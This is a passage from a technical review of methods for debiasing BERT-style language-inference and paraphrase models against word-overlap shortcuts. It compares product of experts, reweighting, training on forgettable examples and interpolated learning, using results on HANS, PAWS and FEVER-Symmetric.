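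Scores on these test sets can vary widely between training runs of the same model, so a single run is weak evidence that a debiasing method works. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI without debiasing, changing only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's held-out data, but from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed HANS pairs that reorder the premise's words. Those pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so this variation alone can move the overall score by about eight points, more than most debiasing methods gain. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) attributes part of the problem to building test sets from rules and templates, which produce many near-identical examples that a model tends to get right or wrong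 together.

Other groups found gains of similar size. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, averaging four runs, raised HANS accuracy from 61.9% to 66.3% with product of experts and to 69.3% with debiased focal loss. These methods lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.3 and 0.6 points, respectively. Utama and colleagues, averaging five runs, raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.2% with product of experts and to 69.1% with confidence regularization. Their product of experts lowered accuracy on MNLI's test set by 1.6 points, while confidence regularization, which was meant to preserve MNLI accuracy, left it unchanged.

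He and colleagues report their DRiFt results as F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for each class, which correspond to an overall accuracy of about 52% for ordinary training and 69% for DRiFt with hand-picked overlap features. This is the largest gain among the early papers, but they trained the debiased model for eight epochs and the baseline for four, so longer training may explain some of it. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

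### Why the learned-mixin gained least

The learned-mixin is the most flexible of these methods because of its gate, but it scored nearly the same as ordinary training on both halves of HANS and on MNLI. The gate may have closed, as it did in question answering, which would explain the similar scores. Adding the entropy penalty more than doubled the gain, which fits this explanation. Clark and colleagues do not report gate values for HANS, so this is an inference.

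They also suggest that runs varied a lot in this setting and that combining two models may add to the instability. This would explain noisy scores better than low ones. The learned-mixin's results varied slightly less between runs than those of reweighting, which did best.

The learned-mixin did better on VQA-CP, a set of questions about images in which the usual answer to each type of question differs between the training and test data. It raised accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%, while product of experts reached only 39.9%. The gate's value also correlated with the bias-only model's accuracy (rank correlation of 0.77). A gate can help when the input indicates how reliable the shortcut is. In VQA-CP, a question's opening words indicate how reliable the typical answer is, but MNLI may contain too few exceptions to the overlap rule for a model to learn when the rule fails.

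The learned-mixin does not always learn to ignore the bias-only model on MNLI either. When Utama and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model and kept the entropy penalty, the learned-mixin lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 80.5%, a bigger loss than with product of experts.

### Gains on one half of HANS, losses on the other

Half of the pairs in HANS are entailed, but Clark and colleagues' ordinary BERT models answered "entailment" for about 86% of them all. Any change that makes a model answer "entailment" less often will raise its score on the non-entailed half, even if the model gets no better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. Product of experts gained 45 points on the non-entailed half and lost 34 on the entailed half, while reweighting gained 34 and lost 21.

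Reweighting did not improve overall accuracy on the third of HANS in which the hypothesis reorders words from the premise, as in the judge-and-actor pairs. It raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 49% to 77% but lowered it on the entailed pairs from 96% to 68%, leaving overall accuracy on this third at 72.7%. Product of experts reduced it to 67.5%. The learned-mixin with the entropy penalty did best here, at 78.5%, although it trails both methods on HANS as a whole. All the net gain from reweighting and product of experts came from hypotheses that copy an unbroken stretch or a whole clause of the premise, where accuracy rose by roughly 9 to 12 points.

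Two models with the same overall score can perform very differently on the two halves of the test set. The debiased focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues scored 69.3% overall, almost exactly what reweighting scored for Clark and colleagues, but it scored 90.0% on the entailed half and 48.5% on the other. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts scored 96.0% and 36.6%, compared with 64.7% and 71.2% for the method of the same name in the table above. The two versions use different bias-only models, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train theirs jointly with the main model. Either difference could change how well the model does on one half relative to the other.

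The 90% figure also shows little sign of a reversal on HANS, whereas focal loss with γ = 2 taught the reversed shortcut in the earlier worked example. That example assumed that the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on most pairs, but real ones seldom give it such a high probability. The overlap model of Utama and colleagues gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on only 12% of MNLI's training examples.

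Deleting the easy examples outright shows how far this trade-off can go. He et al. removed every training example that their overlap classifier got right and trained BERT on the rest. On each part of HANS, BERT's F1 was between 66 and 67 for non-entailment and 10 or less for entailment. A model that always answered "non-entailment" would get 66.7 and 0. Accuracy on MNLI dropped to 51.7%, though the model would have looked successful if judged only on the non-entailed half of HANS.

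Erasing a feature from the representation can also reduce accuracy on some examples. LEACE alters a model's internal vectors so that a linear classifier can no longer recover a chosen feature from them. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that LEACE improved scores on non-entailed pairs but cut accuracy on entailed pairs to 72% with BERT and 59% with RoBERTa. This is consistent with the earlier warning about erasing word overlap.

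### PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric

PAWS shows the same exchange for paraphrases. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on Quora question pairs and scored the two classes separately:

| Training | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, non-paraphrases | Average of the two | QQP, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 | 9.8 | 53.4 | 88.4 |
| Learned-mixin | 69.7 | 51.7 | 60.7 | 77.5 |
| Product of experts | 71.0 | 49.9 | 60.5 | 80.8 |
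| Confidence regularization | 91.0 | 19.8 | 55.4 | 85.0 |

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report overall accuracy across both classes of 34.3% for ordinary training and 39.8% for confidence regularization, which implies that about 28% of the test pairs are paraphrases. With that share, overall accuracy is about 57% for the learned-mixin and 56% for product of experts, more than 20 points above ordinary training. However, a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score 72%. The average of the two classes' accuracies is a fairer measure, because any constant answer scores 50%, and on that measure the gain is about 7 points. The loss on ordinary data is also larger than for MNLI. Accuracy on QQP's own paraphrases fell by 7.6 points with product of experts and 10.9 points with the learned-mixin.

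Confidence regularization barely changed the PAWS score, probably because the overlap shortcut works so well in QQP. The bias-only model classifies almost 80% of the training pairs correctly, and it gives the right answer a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them. Most of the softened targets are therefore close to uniform, so the model learns little from them about either class.

Reported gains on FEVER-Symmetric differ between papers. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report that product of experts raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3%, with a slight improvement on FEVER's own held-out data. Utama and colleagues ran product of experts five times and report a rise from 57.9% to 61.7% on the set's first version, while accuracy on FEVER fell from 85.8% to 83.3%. In their comparison, confidence regularization scored 60.5% on FEVER-Symmetric, and an older reweighting scheme based on the word pairs in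 each claim scored 61.7%. With about 700 test pairs, sampling error alone is nearly two points, so the order of these methods means little. Only confidence regularization improved accuracy on FEVER in their experiments, by 0.6 points.

### Newer methods and current scores

The strongest recent results come from a method that doesn't change the examples' weights at all. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train TinyBERT on the task and treat the examples it gets wrong as the minority. When the main model then processes a majority example *i*, they mix its representation with that of a randomly chosen minority example *j* that has the same label:

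*z* = (1 − λ) · *R*(*xᵢ*) + λ · *R*(*xⱼ*)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always contributes at least half. An entailed pair with high overlap takes on some of the features of an entailed pair that the weak model could not solve. During training, overlap becomes a less reliable sign of entailment, and the features that both pairs share become more useful. Training still uses the full set of examples, which should limit any drop in performance on ordinary data.

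Korakakis and colleagues reran several older methods alongside their own, with five runs of BERT-base each:

| Training | HANS | PAWS | FEVER-Symmetric | MNLI | QQP | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 33.8 | 55.9 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 88.4 |
| Product of experts | 69.7 | 51.3 | 61.9 | 83.8 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 71.9 | 52.7 | 62.4 | 84.7 | 89.8 | 87.1 |
| TinyBERT as bias-only model | 71.8 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 83.8 | 88.3 | 85.6 |
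| Interpolated learning | 75.6 | 56.9 | 68.7 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 87.8 |

Interpolated learning scores highest on all three challenge sets and lowers scores on each task's own data by less than a point. Its lead on HANS is several times the variation between runs. Larger models score higher with and without it. Interpolated learning raised the scores of T5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS, from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS and from 72.4% to 79.7% on FEVER-Symmetric. Even without debiasing, T5-3B beat the best debiased BERT on HANS. Using a bigger model with more pretraining therefore raised the HANS score more than any change to the loss did, though interpolated learning still improved the bigger model.

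These results warrant caution. Korakakis and colleagues compared four ways of drawing λ and reported the effect on HANS itself, so their choice of method may have favored that test. They report 52.7% for confidence regularization on PAWS, 13 points above the score implied by Utama and colleagues' results. They also report that corrupting 5% of MNLI's training labels lowered ordinary training's score from 84.9% to 41.8%, which is hard to believe because BERT usually tolerates far more label noise. On PAWS, even T5-3B scores below what a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would probably get.

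Papers from 2026 report lower HANS scores for BERT. In three runs, *UNMASK* found 52.4% for ordinary training, 63.8% for product of experts and 65.0% for its best variant of product of experts. On the non-entailed pairs that reorder the premise's words, product of experts averaged 54% with a standard deviation of 19 points. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports 62.3% for a method that uses rewritten training pairs, about the same as Clark and colleagues' undebiased model in 2019.

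### From higher accuracy to less reliance

A higher score on HANS does not prove that a model relies less on word overlap, partly because baselines vary between papers. Published averages for undebiased BERT-base range from 52.4% in *UNMASK* to 62.9% in Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, a gap wider than most gains from debiasing. A debiased model scoring 65% would be 12.6 points above the first baseline but only 2.1 above the second, so scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other.

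Tuning on the test set raises accuracy further. To compare their method fairly with Clark and colleagues' tuned learned-mixin, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried five values of γ and kept the one that did best on HANS. HANS accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.0%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.8%. The 2.7-point gain on HANS is about as large as the difference between many of the methods. The paper reports both HANS figures, and the untuned one is the better estimate of what a user could expect.

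Some of the improvement is also unrelated to the shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained a model on its teacher's predictions without rescaling them, so they used no bias-only model. HANS accuracy still rose from 61.1% to 64.4%, which is 3.3 of the 8 points the full method gained. They attributed this to the general regularizing effect of distillation.

A deeper problem is that every pair in HANS has complete word overlap. A model relies on overlap if it treats high-overlap pairs differently from low-overlap pairs when the relation between the sentences is the same, and HANS has no low-overlap pairs to compare. A model that became less likely to answer "entailment" on all pairs would also score higher on HANS. Good MNLI scores limit the size of such a shift but don't rule it out. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that undebiased BERT can already separate many of the entailed and non-entailed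 pairs in HANS if it answers "entailment" only when its confidence is extremely high.

Each challenge set also covers only the shortcut that its designers had in mind. When Karimi Mahabadi et al. debiased BERT against hypothesis-only cues, it gained up to 1.7 points on the MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but lost more than a point on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap. Using the hypothesis-only model together with one that targets overlap recovered most of the gain from each. In He et al., however, DRiFt reached about 67% on HANS with a hypothesis-only model, which has no access to overlap. Longer training may be part of the reason, but the result still shows that a gain on HANS need not come from targeting overlap.

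Two tests of the same shortcut can give conflicting results. He and colleagues also used a stress test that appends an irrelevant phrase such as "true is true", which lowers the overlap between two sentences without changing how they relate. A model that depends on overlap should miss entailments on this test. DRiFt with overlap features, their best method on HANS, got an entailment F1 of 15.0, compared with 19.2 for ordinary training. They suspect that the odd phrases disturb the model in other ways, which would make the stress test also a poor measure of reliance on overlap. In the comparison by Korakakis and colleagues, product of experts gained 7.3 points on HANS but lost one point on a set of MNLI stress tests.

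Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut more directly by correlating each model's loss on individual examples with the bias-only model's loss. The correlation was lower after debiasing, and on HANS the method with the lowest correlation also had the highest accuracy. This supports the claim that the debiased models behave less like the bias-only model, although a model that had merely learned to avoid the bias-only model's answers would show the same pattern.

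*Peel, Don't Whack* measures how often a model changes its answer when an edit alters a shortcut feature but should not change the label. Every edit-based method in the paper lowered this flip rate on MNLI pairs without reducing ordinary accuracy. However, training against one kind of edit lowered HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 56.6%, and HANS accuracy reached 62.3% only with six kinds. A model can thus become less sensitive to one shortcut and do worse on a test built around another.

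## Training a second time on forgettable examples

The methods described so far use a bias-only model's predictions throughout the main model's training. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues use a weak model only to select examples. They train the main model as usual, then briefly train it again on the examples that the weak model never learned, or learned and then forgot. They first described the method in *Robust Natural Language Inference Models with Example Forgetting* (2019) and published a revised version in 2021.

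### What counts as forgetting

The selection rule comes from *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018). A forgetting event occurs when a network classifies a training example correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. Checking every example after every update would take too long, so Toneva and colleagues check an example only when it appears in a training batch, which happens once per epoch.

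An example is forgettable if it has at least one forgetting event. Examples that the network never gets right have no forgetting events, but Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues count them as forgettable too. The table shows invented five-epoch records for three sentence pairs.

| Premise and hypothesis | Correct answer | Epochs 1 to 5 | Forgetting events | Forgettable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor / The actor paid the judge | Entailment | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | No |
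| I don't care / I care | Non-entailment | 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge / The actor paid the judge | Non-entailment | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | Yes, never learned |

Any example that is wrong at the last check is forgettable, because the network either never learned it or forgot it. The forgettable set therefore consists of the final errors plus examples like the second pair, which the network forgot and then relearned. A pair with the record 0 0 0 0 1 would not count as forgettable, even though the network got it wrong four times before learning it.

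Toneva and colleagues found that 31% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were not forgotten in any of five runs. Deleting the least-forgotten 30% of the dataset did not lower test accuracy, which suggests that the forgettable images carry most of the useful information. But when they randomly changed 20% of the labels, the mislabeled images were forgotten most. A forgettable set can therefore contain both informative and mislabeled examples.

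### Selecting the examples for the second round

The simplest weak model is a bag-of-words network with 560,000 parameters, which combines the word vectors of each sentence, ignoring their order. It represents the two judge-and-actor pairs in the table identically, so it always gets one of them wrong. If it learns the overlap rule, the non-entailed pair becomes forgettable.

After five epochs, the bag-of-words network had 100,345 forgettable examples, about a quarter of MNLI's training set. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then sampled 63,390 of these so that each label made up a third of the set. Without this balancing, the second round could have changed how often BERT predicts each label just because the label proportions had changed. The balanced set from a recurrent network, which reads the words in order, had 46,740 examples, and the one from BERT itself had 17,748. In the second round,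 BERT trains only on one of these sets, at one-fifth of the first round's learning rate.

### How far forgettable examples are minority examples

There are good reasons to expect a weak model's failures to include many minority examples. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyze a simplified network with two classes. Let β*s* be the strength of the shortcut, β*c* the strength of the features that the task is meant to test, and α the share of majority examples. They prove that if

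β*s* · (2α − 1) > β*c*

then early in training, minority examples have a loss above log 2, the loss of a fifty-fifty guess, and majority examples have a loss below it. If 90% of examples are majority examples, the shortcut only has to be 1.25 times as strong as the real features. Learning minority examples can also take a long time. Tu and colleagues found that BERT needed more than 15 epochs to bring its loss on HANS-like MNLI pairs close to zero.

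The theorem assumes that the shortcut makes a prediction on every example, but complete word overlap occurs in very few MNLI pairs, so most of a weak model's failures on MNLI must have other causes. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) rebuilt the bag-of-words set, which contained about 66,000 examples. Minority pairs were more common in it than in MNLI as a whole, but only 782 examples (1.2%) were non-entailed pairs with complete overlap. Including all non-entailed pairs whose premise contains at least 80% of the hypothesis's words raises the total to 6,350, just under 10%.

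Error sets are also partly enriched for examples that contradict the negation shortcut. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a closely related method, which trains a model briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and then trains a new model on the whole dataset with those examples repeated several times. In the paper's MNLI error set, neutral pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were 2.2 times as common as in the full training data. Entailed pairs with a negation word, which also contradict the shortcut, were only 1.14 times as common. Contradictions with a negation word, which are majority examples, were about a fifth as common.

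The neutral pairs with negation still made up just 2.2% of the error set, because they make up 1% of MNLI and the error set covers roughly 30% of it. Ordinary training did worst on these pairs. Repeating the error set raised accuracy on them from 67.9% to 72.6%, but average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. Liu and colleagues needed validation examples labeled by group to choose the settings, so this method still requires someone to know the shortcut.

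### Results on the challenge sets

Training BERT-base again on the bag-of-words set raised its HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.4% to 83.1%. The HANS gain is about as large as the gains from reweighting and product of experts. The 2019 version reported a gain about twice as large, from 58.3% to 73.7%, with the same kind of weak model. Because HANS scores vary so much between runs, the later, smaller gain is the safer estimate.

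Two controls suggest that extra training alone accounts for only a small part of the improvement, although *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten epochs significantly improves its HANS scores. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues ran the second round on a random subset, HANS accuracy was 63.6%, barely above ordinary training. Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT scored 63.9% after three epochs, 65.8% after 20 epochs, and 73.8% after a second round on forgettable examples.

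Rajaee and colleagues also report accuracy on the two halves of HANS separately. The second round raised accuracy on the non-entailed half from 29.3% to 55.9% and lowered it on the entailed half from 98.5% to 91.8%. Their product of experts scored 62.2% on the non-entailed half and 71.6% on the entailed half, so it gained a little more on the former but lost four times as much on the latter.

The other tasks show gains too. The table gives accuracy before and after a second round of training on the bag-of-words set. XLNet is another pretrained language model from the same period as BERT.

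| Model | PAWS | QQP | FEVER-Symmetric | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.5 → 48.8 | 90.9 → 89.0 | 57.7 → 61.0 | 86.1 → 87.2 |
| BERT-large | 36.0 → 54.4 | 91.2 → 88.3 | 59.7 → 67.8 | 86.9 → 86.5 |
| XLNet-base | 37.1 → 55.2 | 90.9 → 88.2 | 63.9 → 67.8 | 86.4 → 87.5 |
| XLNet-large | 48.4 → 65.2 | 89.2 → 87.8 | 68.8 → 75.3 | 88.2 → 88.7 |

All the PAWS scores are still below the roughly 72% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". The FEVER-Symmetric results are harder to dismiss, because accuracy on FEVER itself also rose in three of the four models.

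Larger models did better even without a second round. On HANS, BERT-large scored 70.6%, about the same as BERT-base after its second round, and XLNet-large scored 76.1%. The second round raised XLNet-large to 83.1%. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) also found, in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, that larger pretrained models consistently did better on MNLI's worst group. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that every model with at least three billion parameters scored between 89% and 94% on a sample of 300 HANS pairs. But the two models with fewer than a billion parameters answered "entailment" on 76% of the pairs.

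A simpler way to find hard examples is to rank them by their loss at the end of training. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tried this with several cutoffs, but forgettable examples gave better results on both MNLI and HANS. A loss ranking can miss examples that the weak model forgot and later relearned, like the second pair in the earlier table. It also needs a cutoff, and finding the best one requires looking at scores on the challenge set.

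### Training on forgettable examples alone

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tested whether the first round of training is necessary by fine-tuning BERT on each forgettable set alone. With the bag-of-words set, BERT scored 68.2% on MNLI and 55.4% on HANS. It scored 79.9% and 51.8% with a random subset of the same size, and 84.5% and 63.1% with the full training set.

Results were much worse with BERT's own forgettable examples. The 2021 table lists 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS, but the paper's text gives 37.9% as the MNLI score. The 2019 version had 38.9% on MNLI and 48.8% on HANS, so the 2021 table probably swaps the two figures. Either way, a random subset of the same size gave a far higher MNLI score of 74.7%.

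Size may partly explain why this result looks like the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. Toneva and colleagues kept about 70% of their images, while the forgettable sets here contain between 5% and 16% of MNLI. But the random subsets show that size is not the whole explanation. The examples that BERT itself fails to retain probably include many with wrong or debatable labels, as the CIFAR-10 experiment with changed labels suggests. A set selected for difficulty also leaves out many of the ordinary examples from which a model learns the task, a danger Gururangan and colleagues warned about.

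BERT's forgettable examples are more useful to a model that has already trained on the full training set. In the 2019 experiments, a second round of training on them raised HANS accuracy to 70.8%, although the weak models' forgettable examples raised it further, to about 74%. The smaller size of BERT's set does not explain the difference, because a sample of the same size from the bag-of-words model's set still worked significantly better. As with product of experts, a stronger model seems to be less useful for identifying the shortcut.

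### Shortcuts that the weak model does not target

The second round on the bag-of-words set, however, brought no improvement on the stress tests described earlier, on adversarial NLI (whose writers set out to fool trained models), or on MNLI-hard (the MNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong). When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead used the forgettable examples of a weak model that is given only the hypothesis, accuracy on MNLI-hard rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. The method does not require a description of the shortcut, but someone still has to choose a weak model that depends on it.

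Even for word overlap, the second round of training reduces the bias only when overlap is high. Rajaee and colleagues grouped SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. When this share was above zero but below 20%, ordinary BERT got 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of the entailed ones. It treated low overlap as evidence against entailment, which they call the reverse bias. Neither a second round on forgettable examples nor product of experts weakened this bias much. Entailed pairs with few shared words may also be harder because recognizing them depends on synonyms and background knowledge, so the gap may overstate the bias. Still, a model that had stopped using overlap should have improved on these pairs too.

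### A new feature or a different threshold

The HANS gain might mean that BERT learned to recognize who did what to whom, or only that it became less likely to answer "entailment". Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues varied the probability threshold for counting BERT's answer as "entailment". Ordinary BERT separates many of the HANS pairs only at a threshold close to 1. After the second round, the best threshold was 0.5, a change they describe as a recalibration.

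The two halves of HANS allow a rough check on how much else changed. Suppose a model's scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the model separates the classes at any threshold:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The measure *d′* is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of entailed pairs that the model labels "entailment", *F* is the share of non-entailed pairs that it wrongly labels "entailment", and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Figures from Rajaee and colleagues give ordinary BERT a *d′* of *z*(0.985) − *z*(0.707), or 1.63, and *z*(0.918) − *z*(0.441), or 1.54, after the second round. For RoBERTa, *d′* falls from 2.13 to 1.70. By this measure, neither model became better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Ordinary BERT with an ideal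 threshold would have scored about 79% on HANS, more than it did after the second round.

The estimate is crude because real scores may not follow bell curves and *z* changes quickly near 100%. If ordinary BERT had got 97.3% of the entailed pairs right instead of 98.5%, its *d′* would be 1.38, and the second round would look like an improvement. A threshold effect and a better signal can also occur together. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) separates them on a different task by choosing thresholds on half of the test scenarios and evaluating on the other half. Better thresholds closed much of the gap between two training methods, but a statistically clear difference remained in six of eight comparisons.

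A changed threshold on HANS could also mean that BERT really does rely less on word overlap. HANS results can't be used to check this, because all HANS pairs have complete overlap. MNLI's held-out data also includes pairs with less overlap, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues split it at the average overlap. After the second round, accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 89.9% to 85.1% where overlap was high and from 76.0% to 73.4% where it was low. If BERT had only given overlap less weight, the low-overlap pairs should have lost less than 2.6 points, or nothing if they share almost no words. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose by 1.4 points at high overlap and 0.4 at low overlap. The second round therefore seems to have made BERT less likely to answer "entailment" in general, especially when the sentences share many words.

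An example in the 2019 version suggests that the representation changed as well. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues took the HANS pair "The banker thanked the tourist" and "The tourist thanked the banker" and looked for the MNLI training pairs with the most similar internal vectors. For ordinary BERT, one of the two nearest was an entailed pair whose sentences differ only in a synonym ("dirt" for "soil") and a dropped adjective. After the second round of training, one of the two nearest was "He sat patiently as she talked" with "She sat patiently as he spoke", a non-entailed pair in which the two people swap roles. The other was about people being thanked, with the same verb but no swap. A single example shows only that such a change can happen.

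BERT might also have memorized the exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that a small group of neurons can memorize minority training examples without improving accuracy on minority test examples. Memorization alone cannot explain the result here, because HANS consists of new sentences built from templates. But if BERT already encoded the information about structure, a much smaller intervention than a second round of training might be enough. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) retrained only the classification layer on a separate part of the training data, and this consistently compared well with Just Train Twice.

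## Experiments that delete or add minority examples

Deleting minority examples and retraining directly tests whether a result depends on them. Tu and colleagues did this to explain why pretrained models do better on HANS. A randomly initialized BERT scored 67.9% on MNLI and 49.9% on HANS, while pretrained BERT-base scored 84.5% and 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large 89.1% and 77.1%. Tu and colleagues suspected that the task data already contained the relevant sentence patterns. Another possible explanation is that pretraining covers enough varied text for a model to handle patterns missing from that data. In MNLI, they found 727 non-entailed pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis (about 0.2% of the training set). In QQP, they found 247 non-paraphrase pairs made of exactly the same words (about 0.07%).

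MNLI contains only a few hundred such pairs, though the exact number depends on how they are counted. McCoy and colleagues found 261 in all of MNLI, while Rajaee and colleagues found 782 in just the forgettable examples, a subset of MNLI. Different handling of punctuation and word forms may explain the discrepancy.

### Deleting high-overlap exceptions from MNLI

Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's non-entailed pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They deleted increasing numbers of these pairs, starting with those that had the most overlap, and retrained the models each time. Once they had deleted 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than the network without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did not change HANS accuracy. Tu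 and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model learn more from a few examples but does not let it extrapolate to patterns it has never seen.

However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, some 35 times the 727 with complete overlap. Most of the deleted pairs had only partial overlap, so the fall to chance can't be attributed to losing the 727 alone. The deletion also made overlap a more reliable cue for entailment, because the entailed pairs with high overlap stayed in. A model could do worse on HANS for that reason, or because it had lost its examples of high overlap without entailment. Random deletion does not separate these explanations. Deleting high-overlap entailed pairs as well, to keep the proportions constant, would separate them better.

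### Why HANS patterns are easier to learn than PAWS patterns

Minority examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI and QQP levels off after about three epochs, which is when many researchers stop training. Tu and colleagues trained for 20 epochs and found that accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. In MNLI's held-out data, average accuracy over all pairs leveled off around epoch 5, but accuracy on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap leveled off around epoch 10. Using average accuracy to decide when to stop may therefore end training before the model has learned the minority examples.

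The benefit of the extra epochs is less clear. Tu and colleagues compare their 62.5% on HANS with the 53.8% that McCoy and colleagues reported, but published scores for undebiased BERT vary by about as much as this difference. The 20-epoch runs by Rajaee and colleagues improved BERT only slightly and did not help RoBERTa (73.3% before, 73.0% after).

Pretraining did much less for PAWS. BERT-base scored 36.1% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%, while the network without pretraining scored 40.6%. To test whether PAWS is harder to learn, Tu and colleagues trained models directly on up to 11,990 examples from each challenge set and tested them on the rest. Every model soon reached 100% on HANS. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly, and the models had difficulty reaching 90% even with all the examples.

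HANS is built from a few templates, so a model that has learned the templates has nearly solved the test. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average against 9.2) and have deeper parse trees (11.4 levels against 7.5), and accuracy on PAWS fell as either measure rose. A model has to detect, for example, that swapping "poor" and "rich" changes the meaning of "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" The 247 exceptions in QQP are probably too few for a model to learn this.

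### Deleting 228 examples from multi-task training

Tu and colleagues then tried to help models learn more from the same few exceptions by training on several datasets at once, with a shared pretrained encoder and a separate classification layer for each dataset. For paraphrases, they supplemented the main dataset, QQP, with MNLI, SNLI and HANS. This raised BERT-base's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% without lowering its accuracy on QQP.

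They repeated the multi-task training after deleting either 228 non-paraphrases with complete overlap from QQP or the 727 non-entailed pairs with complete overlap from MNLI. As controls, they deleted equal numbers of random examples. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Deleted before multi-task training | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| 228 random QQP examples | 91.3 | 44.3 |
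| 228 minority QQP examples | 91.3 | 38.2 |
| 727 random MNLI examples | 91.4 | 45.0 |
| 727 minority MNLI examples | 91.3 | 44.3 |

Removing exceptions that made up just 0.06% of QQP lowered the PAWS score by 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 for random deletion, and did not affect accuracy on QQP. The exceptions in MNLI hardly mattered. Leaving out all of HANS lowered the score by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. The extra datasets therefore seem to help by making the model better at comparing sentences in general, an ability it then applies to the exceptions in QQP.

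After the deletion, the multi-task model still scored 2.1 points higher than the single-task model, which had trained on all 228 minority examples. The gap therefore understates how much multi-task training helps without minority examples. As with other gains on PAWS, part of the rise to 45.9% could come from answering "paraphrase" less often.

The HANS results fit the explanation only partly. About 85% of the 727 exceptions in MNLI reorder the premise's words, so models that learn from them should improve most on the part of HANS that also reorders words. Multi-task training had this effect on BERT-base, raising it by 13.7 points on that part, 2.8 on hypotheses that copy a clause of the premise and 0.4 on those that copy another unbroken stretch. But RoBERTa-base, which had ten times as much pretraining text, beat BERT-base by 12.7, 10.9 and 11.2 points on the same three parts. Tu and colleagues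 describe this gain too as mainly about reordering, but it is nearly even across the three parts. More pretraining may therefore do something besides helping a model learn from the exceptions in MNLI.

### Do the gains from debiasing depend on the same examples?

Tu and colleagues used their deletion experiments to study pretraining and multi-task training, so the results do not show that debiasing works through minority examples. Testing that would require deleting the minority examples from the whole training set and then applying reweighting, product of experts or the learned-mixin. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on language data.

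The losses give some idea of what deleting minority examples would do. If the ten exceptions were deleted from the earlier group of 100 high-overlap pairs, a calibrated bias-only model trained on the remaining 90 would give entailment a probability of 1 on all of them. Reweighting would then give those pairs a weight of zero, and product of experts would give them a gradient of zero. The main model would learn neither the shortcut nor the real rule from high-overlap pairs, and its answers on HANS would depend on how well it generalized from pairs with less overlap. A real bias-only model is never quite certain, so the 90 pairs would still have some effect on the main model, always toward predicting "entailment". In an experiment with a planted shortcut, Sanh and colleagues found that product of experts lost accuracy when very few training examples contradicted the shortcut.

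Work on images supports the same conclusion. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2021) compared debiasing methods on three image datasets with no minority examples and reported that the reweighting methods did badly. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) describes a method that balances the influence of majority and minority images. It cannot run without minority images, but a few are enough for a noticeable gain.

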